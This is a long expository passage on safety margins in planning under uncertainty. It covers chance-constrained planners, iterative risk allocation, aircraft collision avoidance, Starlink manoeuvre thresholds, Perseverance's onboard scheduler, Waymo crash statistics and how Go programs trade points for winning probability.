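| 1 | 1.41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
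| 100 | 1.57 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.2% |

With a penalty of 10, some paths went straight through the obstacle because the penalty was too small to justify a detour. A penalty of 100 stopped this, but the risk still varied more than tenfold with the obstacle's position.

Penalties for failure suit users who know how large a loss a failure would be. Scientists who send a robot to map the seafloor can hardly say how many discoveries the robot is worth. Space missions usually set explicit limits on the probability of failure, according to *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014). Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct their courses by checking whether the chance of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

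### From a probability to a distance

A planner can turn a limit on risk into a physical margin. Suppose a vehicle's position error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. To keep the chance of crossing an obstacle's edge at or below $\delta$, the planned path needs a clearance of

$$m=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error stays below with probability $q$. For an error of 1 metre, the clearances are as follows.

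| Allowed risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 1.28 m | 2.33 m | 3.09 m | 3.72 m | 4.26 m |

Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% adds about a metre of clearance, but lowering it from 0.01% to 0.001% adds only about half a metre. Under the Gaussian assumption, a very low risk therefore requires little more clearance than a low one. The clearance is also proportional to the vehicle's error, so halving the error halves the clearance needed for the same risk.

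Once the planner has widened each obstacle by its clearance, it can use an ordinary route-finding method that ignores uncertainty.

### Dividing the risk

A limit on the probability of failure usually covers a whole trip with many obstacles. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one collision is no more than the sum of the probabilities of the individual collisions. The planner can therefore divide the total allowed risk among the obstacles at each time step and convert each share into a minimum distance from that obstacle.

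Dividing the allowed risk equally across a plan is wasteful. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of crashing during a race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corners.

Their method, iterative risk allocation, works like this:

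1. Give every obstacle an equal share of the risk.
2. Turn the shares into clearances and find the best path.
3. Calculate the risk that this path runs at each obstacle. Where the path touches the edge of the clearance, it uses the whole share. Elsewhere it uses less.
4. Take away part of each unused share, and divide what has been saved equally among the obstacles where the path touches the edge.
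5. Find a new path, and repeat until the improvement is negligible.

No round can make the plan worse, because the previous path still satisfies the new clearances. Ayton and Levine (2016) point out in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that the method works with any route planner that finds the best path for given clearances.

Suppose the position error is 1 metre, the total risk is limited to 1%, and there are three obstacles. Each metre of clearance adds 10 seconds at the first obstacle and 1 second at the second. The third is so far from the path that its risk is practically zero. If each round takes away 70% of an unused share, the method proceeds as follows.

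| Round | Share of first | Share of second | Share of third | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333% | 0.333% | 0.333% | 29.84 s |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.1% | 28.73 s |
| 3 | 0.485% | 0.485% | 0.03% | 28.45 s |
| Final result | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 28.33 s |

The method gets no further because the path touches the edge of the clearance at both remaining obstacles. It doesn't use the fact that clearance costs ten times as much at the first. A planner that optimises the shares directly could give the first obstacle 0.9% and the second 0.1%. The clearances are then 2.366 and 3.090 metres, which add 26.75 seconds. (The very best split, about 0.93% and 0.07%, saves only another 0.02 seconds.)

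Total risk is bounded at 1% in both cases, so better planning provides the same protection with about 6% fewer resources. This supports the pessimists' assumption that a capable planner can leave a safety margin without giving up too much.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore's p-Sulu planner optimises the shares of the allowed risk together with the path and the schedule. It must also choose which side of each obstacle to pass, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. In their tests with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1% limit on the probability of failure, the part of p-Sulu that plans paths lowered the average value of the objective function by 8%, from 0.726 with equal shares to 0.666. The plans with equal shares failed in only 0.02% of simulations, so they left almost all of the allowed risk unused, but they took 0.4 seconds to compute, compared with 55 seconds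 for the optimised plans.

### Results in simulation

Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle, using real measurements of the seafloor in Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as low as possible while keeping the chance of hitting the bottom during a 100-second run below 5%. They compared it with an older method that requires a whole ellipsoid of likely positions to stay in open water, and with one that plans against 20 random samples of the disturbances.

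| Method | Average height | Observed failures | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 99.3 m | under 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| 20 samples | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

Dividing the risk more carefully brought the vehicle 44% closer to the seafloor without exceeding the limit. The sampling method brought it lower still but exceeded the limit, probably because a path chosen for doing well on 20 samples tends to do worse on new ones (the optimizer's curse).

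Several of the later tests compare p-Sulu with Sulu, an earlier planner that ignores uncertainty. On a course with several obstacles, Sulu's path left no clearance and collided in 94% of simulations. The table shows how often the risk-limited plans failed. Its last three rows come from a grid map on which Ono, Pavone and colleagues tested their Mars landing method.

| Test | Limit | Observed failures |
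|---|---|---|
| Obstacle course | 10% | 9.53% |
| Obstacle course | 0.1% | 0.0964% |
| Obstacle course | 0.001% | 0.00095% |
| Air taxi, using the right runways | 10% | 9.1–9.2% |
| Air taxi, avoiding no-fly zones | 0.01% | 0.0026–0.0028% |
| Grid map | 10% | 8.05% |
| Grid map | 1% | 0.81% |
| Grid map | 0.1% | 0.06% |

All these plans stayed within their limits, and most used more than half of the allowed risk. However, the simulations drew their errors from the same distributions that the planners had assumed, so they show that the calculations are sound, but not that real errors follow those distributions. p-Sulu also checks the vehicle's position only at fixed moments, so a planned path can cut across the corner of an obstacle between checks.

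For the air taxi, a small automated aircraft flying between two airports in Massachusetts, p-Sulu's plans were much safer than Sulu's but used roughly 11.5% to 13.6% more fuel. Sulu's plans entered a no-fly zone in 23% to 37% of simulations and almost always failed to meet a runway requirement.

In other cases the cost jumps. When p-Sulu had to cross a room with an obstacle in it, a limit of 10% let it use a narrow gap beside the wall, at a cost of 1.21. A limit of 1% forced it to go round the other side, which tripled the cost to 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84, so most of the increase came from switching routes, as in the two-road example.

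### Landing on Mars

Ono, Pavone and colleagues applied a chance constraint to a simulated Mars landing at a real site, East Margaritifer. The spacecraft corrects its course in three stages, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each correction has a random error. The spacecraft has to avoid rocks and steep slopes while landing close to the places scientists want the rover to visit. The map has four million squares, each a metre wide.

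Their algorithm adds a penalty for a failed landing, solves the resulting MDP, and adjusts the penalty until the calculated risk is within the limit.

| Limit | Expected drive after landing | Calculated upper bound on risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 637.8 m | 0.990% | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 644.8 m | 0.016% | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 645.5 m | 0.0094% | 911 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter lengthened the drive by less than 8 metres, or 1.2%. The increase was small because there was a second good landing area with fewer obstacles. At a limit of 0.1%, the best target moved to this area, and the risk fell far below the limit.

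The last column shows that raising the penalty by about a tenth, from 725 to 801 metres of driving, reduced the risk by a factor of about 60. An engineer who chose the penalty directly could easily have ended up with a very different risk from the one intended.

In a similar study of a Moon landing, the limit on the probability of failure was 10%. Allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 let the spacecraft arrive at a steeper angle, which shrank the area where it might land and shortened the expected drive from 677 to 649 metres.

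### Spending the whole allowance

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but does not reward a planner for reducing it further. Ono, Williams and Blackmore's simulation of a Japanese cargo craft approaching the International Space Station illustrates this. The craft has to stay inside a cone below the station, where its laser can find a reflector, and stop at set points on the way. The limit on the probability of failure was 0.5% for each requirement. The standard approach follows a predetermined path through the middle of the cone. The simulation measures fuel use by the change in velocity.

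| | Sulu | p-Sulu | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cone | 92% | 0.24% | under 0.0001% |
| Misses a stopping point | 100% | 0.29% | under 0.0001% |
| Change in velocity | 7.30 m/s | 7.32 m/s | 8.73 m/s |

p-Sulu used 16% less fuel than the standard approach, a saving of about 12 kg, but its risk was more than 2,000 times as high. Some of the saving therefore came from accepting risk that the standard approach avoids. Compared with Sulu, on the other hand, p-Sulu gained almost all of its safety for less than half a per cent more fuel.

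A planner that minimizes cost under a limit on the probability of failure may sometimes choose an action that is certain to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case with two actions. One costs nothing but always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the plan has to succeed at least 25% of the time, the lowest-cost policy is to choose between the actions at random with equal probability. This policy meets the requirement exactly, at an average cost of 0.5.

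Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target 60% of the time. The standard policy sometimes gave up to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Giving up to save energy makes little sense when failure means a crash, because the energy saved is then of no use. They therefore count only the cost of successful runs, which they do by adding the cost so far to the state, much as a CVaR planner tracks its remaining budget. The average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7, but failed runs could now have a high cost.

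### When failures have a common cause

Boole's inequality adds up the separate risks as if no two failures could happen together. For small independent risks, the sum is only slightly too high. Two independent risks of 0.5% give a total of 0.9975%, compared with a bound of 1%. Vitus and Tomlin (*On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*) found that, in an example with two constraints, the bound was only 0.7% too conservative, compared with 72.9% for the ellipsoid method.

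By contrast, *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes the bound as quite conservative in practice, even with the best possible shares. The number of constraints and the links between them could explain the difference. Suppose a vehicle drives along a wall and the planner checks its position ten times, allowing a total risk of 1%. Equal shares of 0.1% require a clearance of 3.09 metres. But if a single steering error at the start pushes the vehicle off course by the same amount at all ten checks, it fails either all of them or none. The true risk is then 0.1%, and a clearance of 2.33 metres would have been enough to meet the 1% limit.

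*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) treats the errors over a whole trajectory as one event, which avoids adding up separate risks. For example, a planner can take the largest error from each recorded run and find the value that 99% of them stay below. Keeping that much clearance along the whole path accounts for errors that occur together. The method assumes that future errors resemble the recorded ones, but not that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

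Better steering can also reduce the clearance a vehicle needs. Vitus and Tomlin optimised the risk shares and the error-correction rules in turn. In their example, a vehicle with a fixed correction rule had to take a longer route because its vertical error was too large for a shorter passage. Optimising the corrections let the vehicle use that passage and reduced the objective value from 0.184 to 0.146. Optimising the risk shares as well lowered it to 0.116. This fits the pessimists' argument that control can substitute for prediction.

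But corrections use fuel, so the best plan doesn't remove every error. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, found that their method for spacecraft tends to let the final position vary as much as the constraints allow. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) limits this variation by requiring a spacecraft to reach its target on average with a set accuracy. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares of risk and the corrections while the system is running.

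### When the error model is wrong

Strict limits are especially sensitive to misjudging the size of errors. Suppose a planner assumes a position error of 1 metre but the true error is 2 metres. A clearance chosen for a 1% risk then gives a 12% risk, while one chosen for a 0.001% risk gives more than 1.6%, over 1,600 times the limit.

The clearance needed to meet a risk limit also depends on the shape of the error distribution. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses only the mean and variance of the errors, because its errors are generally not Gaussian. The limit then holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, but it can require much more clearance. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, a 1% limit needs 9.95 metres, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian errors, and a 0.1% limit needs 31.6 metres, compared with 3.09. A planner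 can therefore achieve a very low risk with little clearance only if it has a reliable estimate of how rare large errors are.

*U-OBCA* (2026), a method for planning vehicle trajectories, guards against all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the estimated one. Unlike total variation, Wasserstein distance depends on how far the probability has to move as well as how much of it moves.

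Engineers sometimes have no probability distribution for some of the errors they must plan for. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram faced this problem in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, which studied an earlier Mars landing concept. They had good data on errors during atmospheric entry, but only upper limits on the errors in the two later corrections, which relied on new technology. They first marked every position from which the worst possible later errors could cause a failure. Their planner then limited the probability that the entry phase would end in one of those positions.

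### Cars and robots among people

Cars face a similar difficulty because other drivers can do many things that are possible but unlikely. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) argues that guarding against all of them makes a car too cautious, and uses chance constraints to disregard the least likely ones. Checking these constraints exactly takes too long while driving. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) therefore enlarges each obstacle according to the uncertainty about its shape and position, and treats the enlarged obstacles as certain.

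The meaning of a limit also depends on what it covers. *U-OBCA* applies its limit separately to each obstacle at each moment, so a 1% limit does not mean a 1% risk for the whole trip, though a passenger might expect that. If the risk were 1% at each of 100 moments, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. The chance is lower if the risks are linked or the car keeps replanning.

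Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, examine what happens when a robot misjudges its own uncertainty. An overconfident robot breaks its safety limit, and an underconfident one may freeze because every path seems too dangerous. Extreme underconfidence can instead make dangerous paths seem safe. Suppose a robot would hit a pedestrian standing anywhere in a certain square metre, and its best guess puts the pedestrian at the centre of that square. If the standard deviation is half a metre in each direction, the estimated chance of a collision is 47%. If it is 5 metres, the probability is spread so thinly that the estimate falls to 0.6%. A robot with a 1% limit could then drive straight towards the pedestrian's most likely position.

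Their planner accounts for errors in both the robot's position and the pedestrians' predicted movements. In a simulated corridor, its better estimates of uncertainty raised the success rate in the densest crowds by nearly 28% over earlier methods and gave the shortest travel times.

Checking such estimates in the real world takes a lot of data, particularly for strict limits. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of failure is below 1%, a system needs about 300 independent trips without a failure. For a limit of 0.001%, it needs about 300,000.

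## Margins in deployed aircraft, satellites, rovers and cars

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, where researchers decide what can go wrong. Airliners, satellites, Mars rovers and self-driving cars need margins in the real world, and operators and agencies publish some figures on the benefits and drawbacks of those margins. In all four, engineers set part of the margin in advance, and the system sets the rest while it is running.

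### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a device that instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off if another aircraft comes too close. The older version, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies a long list of rules. It assumes that pilots respond in a standard way after 5 seconds.

Pilots don't always follow instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS instructed one pilot to climb, but the pilot descended on the orders of an air traffic controller and hit another aircraft, whose pilot was obeying a TCAS instruction to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that reversing the other pilot's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the system's rules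 did not allow it.

The newer version, ACAS X, treats the problem as an MDP with up to 10 million states, which describe the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. The actions are the possible instructions, including none. A near-collision has a very high cost and an instruction has a low one, with extra costs for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent. ACAS X works as follows:

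1. Before any flight, a computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each state and action, it averages the costs of the states that could come next. This takes about 10 minutes and produces a table of roughly 300 megabytes.
2. In flight, ACAS X uses new sensor readings every second to estimate how likely each state is.
3. It looks up the likely states in the table and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

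The table treats the current state as known, and uncertainty about positions enters only in the last two steps. This resembles the QMDP shortcut, which fails when a planner has to act to get information. That weakness matters little here, because new readings arrive every second whatever ACAS X does.

The model also allows for uncertainty about where the aircraft will go next, which sometimes makes it best to wait. Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at almost the same height, and the model assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to an instruction. An immediate instruction leaves a 0.02% chance of a collision, because it may send the aircraft the wrong way. If ACAS X waits a few seconds, there is an 80% chance that the aircraft will drift safely apart. If they don't, it gives the instruction then, with a 0.05% chance of a collision because less time is left.

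Giving the instruction immediately has an average cost of 1 + 0.0002 × 10,000 = 3. Waiting has an average cost of 0.2 × (1 + 0.0005 × 10,000) = 1.2. In this example, waiting avoids four out of five instructions and halves the chance of a collision, from 0.02% to 0.01%. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that TCAS never delays an alert in this way.

Simulations suggest that ACAS X is safer than TCAS and gives fewer alerts. In tests of the 2012 prototype, out of every 100 near-collisions that would happen without any such device, about 9 still happened with TCAS and about 5 with ACAS X. *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, tested ACAS Xa, a later version for large airliners, on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion hours of European flights.

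| Compared with TCAS | Prototype, 2012 | ACAS Xa, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improvement | 47% | 16–24% if both pilots obey, 47% if one does not |
| Reduction in alerts | 40% | about 60% |

Safety and the false alarm rate could improve at once because TCAS was not making the best use of its information. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of a collision. If engineers changed only the penalties in ACAS X, they would again have to trade safety against false alarms. A higher penalty for collisions would lead to more alerts.

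The improvement is not uniform. On approaches to parallel runways, the prototype gave over a third more alerts than TCAS, because its developers had not included such approaches in the model. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, another version, ACAS Xo, has special modes to prevent these alerts. EUROCONTROL also found TCAS slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carry a collision avoidance device. It recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, since traffic may change in ways the simulations did not cover. Airlines can now use ACAS Xa in Europe, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

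People decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent a collision, and ACAS X calculates when to give an instruction. The developers ran the prototype through six rounds of simulation, and after each round experts specified what to change. FlightGlobal reports that Europe and the United States want ACAS Xa so that aircraft can fly closer together, which would produce too many needless alerts with TCAS. Part of the benefit would then be more traffic in the same airspace.

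### Satellites

When tracking data show that two objects in orbit may pass close to each other, a satellite operator estimates the probability of a collision and moves the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold. In its report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) gives the usual threshold as 1 in 10,000. It moves its own Starlink satellites when the probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times stricter.

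A large fleet needs a strict threshold because small risks add up. An operator that ignored 10,000 encounters, each with a risk just below 1 in 10,000, should expect about one collision. At SpaceX's threshold, it could ignore more than 3 million encounters before expecting one.

How many extra manoeuvres a stricter threshold requires depends on how accurately the operator can predict positions. Suppose two satellites collide if their centres pass within a distance $R$ of each other. If the predicted distance between them is $m$ and the prediction has a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, the probability of a collision is approximately

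$$\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-m^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

when $\sigma$ is much larger than $R$. For an $R$ of 10 metres, the operator moves the satellite if the predicted distance is below these values:

| Prediction error $\sigma$ | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 3 in 10 million | Increase in manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 441 m | 2.5 times |
| 500 m | 589 m | 1,803 m | 9.4 times |
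| 1,000 m | never moves | 3,199 m | |

With accurate predictions, a threshold over 300 times stricter requires only two and a half times as many manoeuvres. The number of manoeuvres grows with the square of the distance, because the other object can pass on any side. With an error of 1,000 metres, an operator using the ordinary threshold would never manoeuvre, even if its best prediction was a direct hit. Like the robot that was too unsure of a pedestrian's position to stop, it would always calculate a risk below its limit. SpaceX's threshold avoids this, but it requires about 17 times as many manoeuvres with an error of 500 metres as with an error of 100 metres.

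The number of Starlink manoeuvres has grown quickly. Early on, when the threshold was 1 in 100,000, Space Intel Report counted 2,219 in six months. The figures below for November 2024 and May 2025 come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the November 2025 figure comes from de Selding's *SpaceX*.

| Six months to the end of | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|
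| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

SpaceX tightened its threshold before the total jumped to 144,404, according to de Selding in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. Its fleet also grew, from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The fourfold increase in maneuvers over 18 months therefore does not mean that space became four times as dangerous. In the latest period, each satellite maneuvered about once every nine days on average.

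The benefit depends on how risky those encounters were. Ignoring all 207,152 would have caused an average of 0.06 collisions if each had carried a risk of 3 in 10 million, and about 21 if each had carried a risk of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX says the manoeuvres have a "considerable cost" but gives no figure. As a further precaution, it removes satellites from orbit when they seem likely to fail, and so loses many that would have kept working.

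A stricter threshold does not help when the data are poor or late. On 22 occasions in the latest period, a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk of a collision as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were too inaccurate or arrived too late. Five of those 19 involved newly launched objects that nobody had yet tracked properly, and another five involved one old spacecraft that is hard to track by radar. The remaining three of the 22 happened when a website for sharing orbital data went down.

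SpaceX's engineers set the margin by choosing the risk threshold, and the software on each satellite starts a manoeuvre by itself when the risk exceeds that threshold. Other operators also benefit from this margin. Apart from cases covered by agreements with SpaceX, their satellites moved out of the way of Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

### Mars rovers

Engineers on Earth usually send the rover Perseverance commands for one to three Martian days at a time, and they cannot step in if an activity takes longer than expected. Until October 2023, they gave each activity a fixed starting time. If drilling usually took two hours but could take three, they would schedule the next activity three hours after drilling began, and the rover would usually wait an hour with its computer and heaters on. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the difficulty of predicting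 how long activities will take as a problem for every Mars rover so far.

Perseverance now has an onboard planner that revises the schedule when an activity fails or finishes early or late. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, Waldram (2025) reports that the scheduled length of an activity no longer includes a margin. If drilling ends early, the rover can start the next activity or go to sleep. It also starts its heaters according to the temperature it measures instead of the coldest temperature engineers on Earth thought possible.

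*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) measured the planner's effect in the first year. The planner saved about 10% of the output of the rover's nuclear generator, or more than 20% of the energy left after essential functions such as communication. It also added nearly 800 metres of driving, mainly because drives could start earlier. Before the planner was introduced, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* had estimated the possible energy saving at up to 20%.

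About half of the saved energy went to waste. The engineers still used cautious estimates of energy use when they decided how much work to send, so the battery was often nearly full and could not store the surplus. The battery's lowest charge was typically more than 12 percentage points above the engineers' minimum, enough for almost two more hours of driving. That year, the rover discarded more than twice as much energy as it used for all its driving.

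One remedy is to send optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy to spare. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that 96% of these succeeded over more than 300 Martian days, adding about 7.7% to the planned activities.

The planner has also made the rover better at coping with delays and failures. On one very cold day, part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than engineers expected from their models and past experience. Under the old system, the arm activity would have failed, as happened eight times with similar delays. The planner waited for the arm to warm up and moved the later activities, which saved two rounds of planning on Earth. In another case, drilling failed twice in a week. Each time, the planner cancelled the activities that depended on it, saving nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The rover then had enough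 energy to finish the sample at the third attempt and drive more than 300 metres in one three-day plan.

This supports the pessimists' argument that a planner can handle surprises without predicting them. The rover reduced both its waiting time and the number of failures by observing what happened. This worked only because most activities could safely start later and the rover's engineers had left some time free.

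Observation also reduces the margin needed for driving. The Perseverance rover steers itself around rocks, but its position estimate becomes less certain as it drives. To compensate, its software enlarges the danger zones on its map until no path is clear of them and the drive ends. In 2024, engineers were testing a method that compares the rover's photographs with a map made from orbit. This reduces the uncertainty to 1 or 2 metres, so the danger zones shrink and the rover can drive more than a kilometre at a time.

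The ability to see and avoid rocks also lets the rover take routes that would otherwise be too risky. Energy Daily reports that in 2023 the rover crossed a dense field of boulders that would have taken weeks to go around. It drove 759 metres instead of the planned 520, largely to avoid rocks that were not visible from orbit.

Engineers still set the limits on what the rover may try, and these limits can slow it down. In March 2024, Perseverance reached ground so rough that its navigation software could find no path that met its safety settings. For two months, people had to plan the drives from photographs. These drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres when the rover navigated by itself.

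The engineers then reviewed the settings and reduced the required clearance under the rover from 25 to 20 centimetres, after confirming that the extra 5 were unnecessary. They also raised the maximum tilt allowed in planning from 16 degrees to 20, and later to 24 after thousands of simulations. They kept a separate rule that stops the rover at a tilt of 25 degrees. The original 16-degree limit had kept the rover well below that threshold but had blocked many drives.

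The team made a similar distinction when choosing where to grind the surface off a rock. It normally allowed for errors of up to three standard deviations in the arm's position. To save a round of planning, it reduced the margin to one and a half when an error would only spoil the scientific result, but kept it at three when an error could damage the rover. The next six attempts all succeeded, and each took two rounds of planning instead of three.

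In all these cases, the rover chose when to act and which way to drive, but people decided how much risk was acceptable. For example, engineers do not let a planned drive take the battery below 40% charge. The onboard planner can use leftover time and energy, but it cannot run the battery below that limit, even for an important observation.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car often has to act before it knows what another driver will do. A branching trajectory planner calculates one path for the next moment, followed by a separate path for each likely action of the other driver. The first path has to keep all the later ones possible.

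Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a junction 30 metres away, where another car may pull out. The braking needed to stop before the junction depends on how long the planner waits:

| Time before braking | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 1 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

If the other driver's intention will be clear within a second, the planner can keep its speed until then. It needs only moderate braking if the other car pulls out, and loses no time if the other car waits. A planner that must commit to a single safe path has to brake every time. One that assumes the other car will wait, and replans if it pulls out, may not replan until 2.5 seconds have passed, when even full braking on a dry road is probably not enough.

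The planner can also slow down slightly while it waits. Braking at 1 m/s² during the first second reduces the braking needed afterwards from 2.5 to about 2 m/s². The planner calculates how much to slow down, but its designers set the limit on braking and the probability below which it ignores another driver's possible action.

The best public record of safety comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

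| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |

For the most serious crashes, this means about 3 instead of an expected 58. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles and exclude motorways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities, but it does not affect the 95% figure, which counts only police-reported crashes.

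The size of the reduction varies between cities mainly because human crash rates vary. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 6.71, a 90% reduction. In Los Angeles, the rates were 0.86 and 2.49, a 65% reduction.

These figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from keeping a larger margin. Waymo's cars also look in every direction at once and never drive drunk or tired, which should prevent crashes without slowing them down. The comparison covers crashes and miles but not travel times or needless stops, so it leaves out the drawbacks of Waymo's driving style.

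The types of crash offer one hint about the downside of caution. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Cautious cars that brake unexpectedly could be one cause. But even a car that never hit anything would sometimes be hit from behind, and the figures do not separate the two explanations.

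## Game-playing systems that maximise the chance of winning

Go programs play cautiously when they are ahead, although their designers rewarded them only for winning and used no uncertainty sets, risk measures or limits on failure. Engineers, by contrast, deliberately gave airliners, satellites and rovers their margins.

### Slack moves in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. White gets bonus points, usually 7.5, for moving second. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of its lead.

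Suppose one move wins by 1 point with probability 0.99, another wins by 20 points with probability 0.90, and both lose by 1 point otherwise. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the first move averages 0.98 and the second 0.80, so the program plays the first. It gives up about 17 points on average for a better chance of winning, because the margin of victory doesn't count in its objective.

Some of these "slack" moves don't buy any safety. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, model the chance of winning as

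$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta L}}$$

where $L$ is the expected lead in points and $\beta$ measures how certain that lead is. If $\beta$ is 0.5, falling from 1 point ahead to 4 points behind cuts the chance of winning from 62% to 12%. Falling from 20 points ahead to 15 lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points, which is probably less than the error in the program's estimate. The program then can't reliably tell a good move from one that throws away 5 points.

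Giving up points matters if the program's estimate of its chance of winning is wrong. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a discussion on a Go forum, one participant suggests choosing the higher-scoring move whenever it is only very slightly more likely to lose, because extra points are a buffer against the program's blind spots. The problem may have appeared in DeepMind's own tests. Okun, who reported from the Ke Jie match, writes that the 2017 version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the 2016 version, meaning that a game between them would be even if the older version started with three extra stones. Professionals suspected that the older version, once ahead, played slowly and let its opponent catch up. Maximising the chance of winning therefore protects the program against risks that its model includes, but can use up the points that would protect it if the model is wrong.

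KataGo, a Go program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, adds a bonus for points:

$$c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the final lead, $x_0$ is the program's expected lead from the current position, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ sets the importance of points. The bonus levels off, so huge but unlikely gains have little effect on the program's choice of move. With an expected lead of 1 point on a board 19 lines wide, the two moves score as follows.

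| Objective | Win by 1, probability 0.99 | Win by 20, probability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 0.980 | 0.800 |
| With bonus, $c$ = 0.4 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| With bonus, $c$ = 0.5 | 0.980 | 1.022 |
| Average points | 0.98 | 17.9 |

Wu trained KataGo with $c = 0.5$ for two days and then lowered it to 0.4. In this example, that small change switches the choice back to the safer move.

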